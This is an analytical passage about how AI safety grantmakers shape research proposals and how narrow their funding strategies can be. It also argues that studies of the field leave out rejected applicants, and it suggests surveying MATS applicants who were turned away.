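The former governance grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. About a third of this person's time went on other work, such as advising grantees, introducing potential collaborators and referring candidates for jobs. Grantmakers are brokers as well as gatekeepers, and most of the brokerage leaves no public record. Jake Mendel, on Coefficient Giving's technical team, has written that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He writes public calls, pitches research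 agendas to promising researchers and steers applicants towards different or more ambitious projects.

This is direct testimony that a funder's staff influence what people propose. But it comes from people explaining why their job matters, in posts meant partly to recruit more grantmakers, so they had reason to emphasise their influence. The researchers they pitched to might remember having the idea before the pitch.

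The former grantmaker said that even after a decade of grantmaking, Coefficient Giving had a surprising number of important areas that few staff had studied in any depth, and that looking into one for a week or so could turn up exciting opportunities. Questions such as which threats matter most and which gaps nobody is filling were still open. Some neglected agendas may therefore have gone unnoticed rather than been considered and rejected.

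Individual grantmakers can also be narrow on purpose. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who expects unaligned superintelligence to be catastrophic almost by default, and who supports only projects that might delay or avert it. Technical work must be ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. The ecologist's early-warning signs for markets would probably fail that test. A field with many such grantmakers could be anywhere from very uniform to very varied, depending on how much their theories of the danger differed.

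### The people nobody interviewed

All of these accounts depend on who had the chance to speak.

| Source | Who spoke | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | Senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others, in 31 interviews | MATS |
| MATS Research, late 2025 | Hiring managers, research leads and funders, in 23 interviews | MATS, from its knowledge of the field |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | AI safety experts, in 17 interviews | The interviewer |
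| Transformer | Academics, heads of nonprofits and a former OpenAI employee, among others | A journalist |

None of these sources is based on a deliberate search for people who had applied, failed and left. MATS says in its second study that the shortage of mentors keeps promising candidates out of the field, but the study's evidence comes from the people who turned those candidates down. The CAIP head is an exception, but he had already run a funded organisation and had a large forum audience. Someone whose first application failed has less reason to write about it and fewer readers.

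Such people would not be hard to find. At its 2026 size and acceptance rate, MATS turns away roughly 1,600 to 2,900 applicants per round, and it has their contact details. An interviewer could ask a random sample what they had wanted to study, whether they changed the idea to suit a mentor, and what they worked on afterwards. Joanna Kempner's interviews in other sciences show that people will answer questions like these. People who never applied would be harder to reach, and an interviewer would have to look for them in other fields, such as among ecologists who had considered working on AI.
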